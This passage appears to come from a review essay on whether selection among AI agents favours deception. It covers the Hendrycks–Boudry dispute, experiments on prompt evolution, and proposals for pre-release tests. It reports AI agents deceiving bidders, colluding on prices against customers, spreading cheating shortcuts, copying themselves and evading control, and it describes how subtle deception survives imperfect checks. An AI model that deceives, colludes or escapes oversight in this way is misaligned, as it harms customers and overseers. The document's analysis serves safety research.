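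Transmission is fairly reliable within a company, which can keep most of a prompt from one version to the next. Companies also borrow from each other. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when such borrowing tangles the lines of descent. This seems too strong, because a useful instruction spreads faster if competitors can copy it. A change of model is a bigger threat to inheritance. In the prisoner's dilemma, different models given the same label played very differently, so a prompt that worked well with one model may work badly with its successor.

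Selection is probably where the experiments least resemble real use. Users stay with an assistant because their employer pays for it, it came with their phone or it stores their files. If switching is as much trouble to a user as losing 5 points, an assistant that earns 3 points less than its rival can keep that user indefinitely. None of the experiments includes such a barrier to switching.

The experiments also leave out testing before release, which removes some variants. Selection by users after release can undo this effect. Suppose that half of 100 candidate assistants flatter their users. Testing rejects 80% of the flatterers and 10% of the others, which leaves 10 flatterers among 55 assistants, or 18%. If users then keep 60% of the flatterers and 20% of the others, 6 of the remaining 15 assistants are flatterers, or 40%.

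### The dispute over natural selection of AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most successful AI agents will probably deceive people and gain power. The argument has four main premises:

1. AI systems vary, differ in success and pass on features, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces determines which systems succeed, and pushes people to hand over more decisions.
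3. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.
4. The conditions that make altruism pay among organisms, such as kinship and reciprocity, are unlikely to hold between people and far more capable AI systems.

The experiments confirm that the first premise is easy to satisfy. A system prompt, a request to rewrite it and a rule about bankruptcy are enough, although the researchers had to supply all three. Boudry and Friederich largely accept this premise. They object that the prediction of selfishness assumes blind selection, with nobody in charge, while Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting.

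Boudry and Friederich's counterexample is domestication, in which people control reproduction. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often killed dogs that attacked people. All of Lewontin's conditions held, yet selfish behaviour lowered a dog's chance of having offspring. They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people also bred fighting dogs and could breed lethal military AI the same way.

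They use aviation to argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Because plane crashes are hard to miss, the example applies best to traits that customers or regulators can observe. In the arithmetic market with token charges, by contrast, payment did not depend on whether answers were right, and accuracy collapsed. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems also have a cost or limit on tokens. They expect poor work to be less successful where someone verifies it, which does not happen in every field.

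In all the experiments where selection acts on agents, researchers chose the scoring and controlled the copying, so the process is closer to domestication than to natural selection in the wild. The experiments therefore cannot show what would happen if AI systems reproduced without permission. They do show that selfishness is only one possible outcome, since some Claude populations became more generous in the donor game, while large groups sharing a resource mostly turned selfish. The third premise is too general to predict the outcome in every environment.

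*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The paper describes even breeding as dangerous. Breeding animals for fur colour or milk yield has little effect on whether people can control them, but selecting AI systems for intelligence may make them better at deceiving people and escaping control, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026).

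In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), an essay later condensed for *PNAS*, Boudry argues that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to write code and use the internet. The experiments on strategy texts also cannot settle whether more capable agents are harder to control, since the model's weights never change during a run.

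The experiments have more bearing on a second exchange. Müller and colleagues argue that when models are freely available, many users and competitors select among them, which looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that the different kinds of dogs and crops also came from many independent breeders, so a variety of selectors should make one type less likely to take over. But many selectors preserve variety only if they want different things. In the simulation with 512 users, each user decided separately whether to copy a peer, and in groups of 64, selfish GPT users still became the majority in two of the three games.

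Imperfect control can also favour deception that is hard to find, a problem Müller and colleagues compare to antibiotic resistance. Suppose that 100 prompts lead to obvious deception and 10 to subtle deception. If a check removes 90% of the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones, two rounds leave about one obvious case and eight subtle ones, so there is much less deception overall but most of what remains is subtle. Boudry accepts that trying to eradicate AI systems reproducing in the wild would favour those that evade control, but he expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

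In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. A simple calculation supports this last point. If an assistant passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million daily uses. Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They do not attribute this ability to evolution but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

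Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), responds that dog breeders also judged only outward traits for thousands of years. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. Genes have "interests" in his sense because of a feedback loop between their effects and their future numbers. By that definition, the prompts in the arithmetic market had interests too, since agents that saved tokens were more likely to pass on their prompts. If a provider copies the prompts of assistants that make the most sales, and deception increases sales, deceptive prompts will have the same kind of stake. Finding out whether providers do this requires examining their procedures, since a definition of deception can't settle it.

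The two sides also disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues want regulation to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution also harms people, and blames opposition to genetically modified Golden Rice for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. Both sides still support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

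Other philosophers question whether selfishness is the right thing to fear, as Ramsey and Tao (2026) do in *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports Boudry and Friederich's position on domination and predicts that selection for usefulness will produce sycophancy, where an AI system pleases its users at the expense of honesty. It identifies the danger as chatbots that confirm unhealthy beliefs. The arithmetic market is a milder example of harm without selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues write that its cheap, useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish ones, but no agent was pursuing its own interest.

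### Deception, collusion and cheating without generations

Agents can also adapt to competition without any of them being replaced. For example, the bidding agents in Ying and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* rewrote their own instructions, but no bidder disappeared and no other agent inherited the new text.

Adding selection could spread such a text quickly. One model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after a revision, so a company that made copies in proportion to contracts won would copy the revised instructions almost five times as often as the original. The advantage would shrink as deceptive bidders met each other more often, because one of the two always loses. Clients could also reverse it by checking the claims afterwards. Ying and colleagues' result therefore makes selection for deception plausible in markets where clients cannot check claims, but does not measure it.

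In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) studied agents that set prices. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, a separate language model, the "meta-optimiser", wrote strategic guidance for two competing agents, which used it to coordinate their prices. The guidance changed, but the agents were not replaced. In a population under selection, guidance that helps agents collude would instead have to spread from the agents that already had it. Deployment may sometimes be closer to Tian's setup, because if two competing shops use the same provider's assistant, a single update to its system prompt reaches both.

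Cheating could also spread if agents that can see each other's work copy a teammate's shortcut. Under selection, a strategy is copied only after it scores well, but agents can imitate a shortcut before it has been scored. The habit could then spread through a network during a single task, and a provider that removes the worst-performing agents every month would act too late to stop it.

Companies can also train a model's weights for competitive success. Pilgrim and colleagues cite *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which found more harmful behaviour in agents fine-tuned to win an audience's approval. Restoring an old system prompt would not undo this training.

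### When cooperation harms outsiders

Most of the experiments treat cooperation as desirable, and within their games it is, because everyone affected is a player. In Tian's pricing experiment, though, cooperation between the agents could harm customers, who were not players.

Suppose that two shops sell a product that costs them $10 each, and their agents can charge $20 or $16. At $20, 80 customers buy. At $16, 90 do. If the prices are equal, the shops share the customers equally, and otherwise the cheaper shop gets them all. The profits form a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $20 is the cooperative move:

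| | Other shop charges $20 | Other shop charges $16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop charges $20** | $400 each | $0, and $540 for the other |
| **Shop charges $16** | $540, and $0 for the other | $270 each |

With these profits, a shop facing a tit-for-tat partner earns more by always charging $20 than by always undercutting if the chance of another round is above about 52%. The agents don't need to exchange messages or be told to collude. When both shops charge $20 instead of $16, they make $260 more between them, the 80 remaining customers pay $320 more in total, and ten others buy nothing.

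Whether people should want agents to cooperate depends on whom it harms. If agents collude to keep prices high, an experiment that measured only their payoffs would count this as a success, since joint profit is as high as possible and no agent defects. The abilities that help agents maintain a shared resource, such as remembering partners and punishing those who break an agreement, can also help them keep prices high or hide each other's mistakes. Horiguchi and colleagues' agents even developed a rule against punishing cheats.

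Selection among groups does not remove this problem. If the most profitable groups of sellers are copied the most, selection will favour effective cartels. Including customers' losses in the score would reverse the ranking in this example, but somebody has to measure those losses first.

### What to measure before release

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose starting with whether a deployment contains an evolutionary loop at all. They would check five properties:

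- whether the system can create new instances without a person;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or other components persist and can be inherited;
- whether anything rewrites, merges or retrains them;
- which rewards, sales figures or other pressures determine what remains;
- what the system can reach, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The answers may be yes even for a single long-running agent. Rana and Singh cite *Continual Harness* (2026), a system that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. They want developers of high-impact agents to record how prompts, tools and memories descend from earlier versions. They would also make release depend on fixed limits, including shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions and a ban on unsupervised self-deployment.

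These checks are useful against uncontrolled copying, but the two pricing agents could stay within all the limits on autonomy because they never copy themselves or obtain new computers. Finding their collusion requires testing the population of agents as well as the product.

Such a test for a pricing assistant could begin with several shops that use the new assistant, others that use rival products, and simulated customers with known budgets. Testers would vary the number of shops using the new assistant from one to all of them, because an assistant that competes normally against rivals may collude with copies of itself. As well as profit, they would record prices, customers' losses and how often the assistant makes false claims.

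The next stage would add the selection that the provider expects in practice. If the provider plans to keep the most profitable prompts, the testers would do the same for several generations, using the revision procedure that its engineers or models will use. A neutral condition would show how much of the change comes from revision. The testers should also measure qualities that nobody pays for, such as accuracy in the market with token charges.

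Finally, they could insert one agent that cheats or deceives and count how many others start to do the same, first without replacing any agents and then over several generations. If cheating spreads within a single generation, stricter selection between releases will not stop it, and the provider needs to limit what agents can see of each other's work or intervene during a run. If it spreads only between generations, changing the score or the choice of parents may be enough. Both tests need repeating with different mixtures of models, because a safe result in one population may depend on which competitors were in it.
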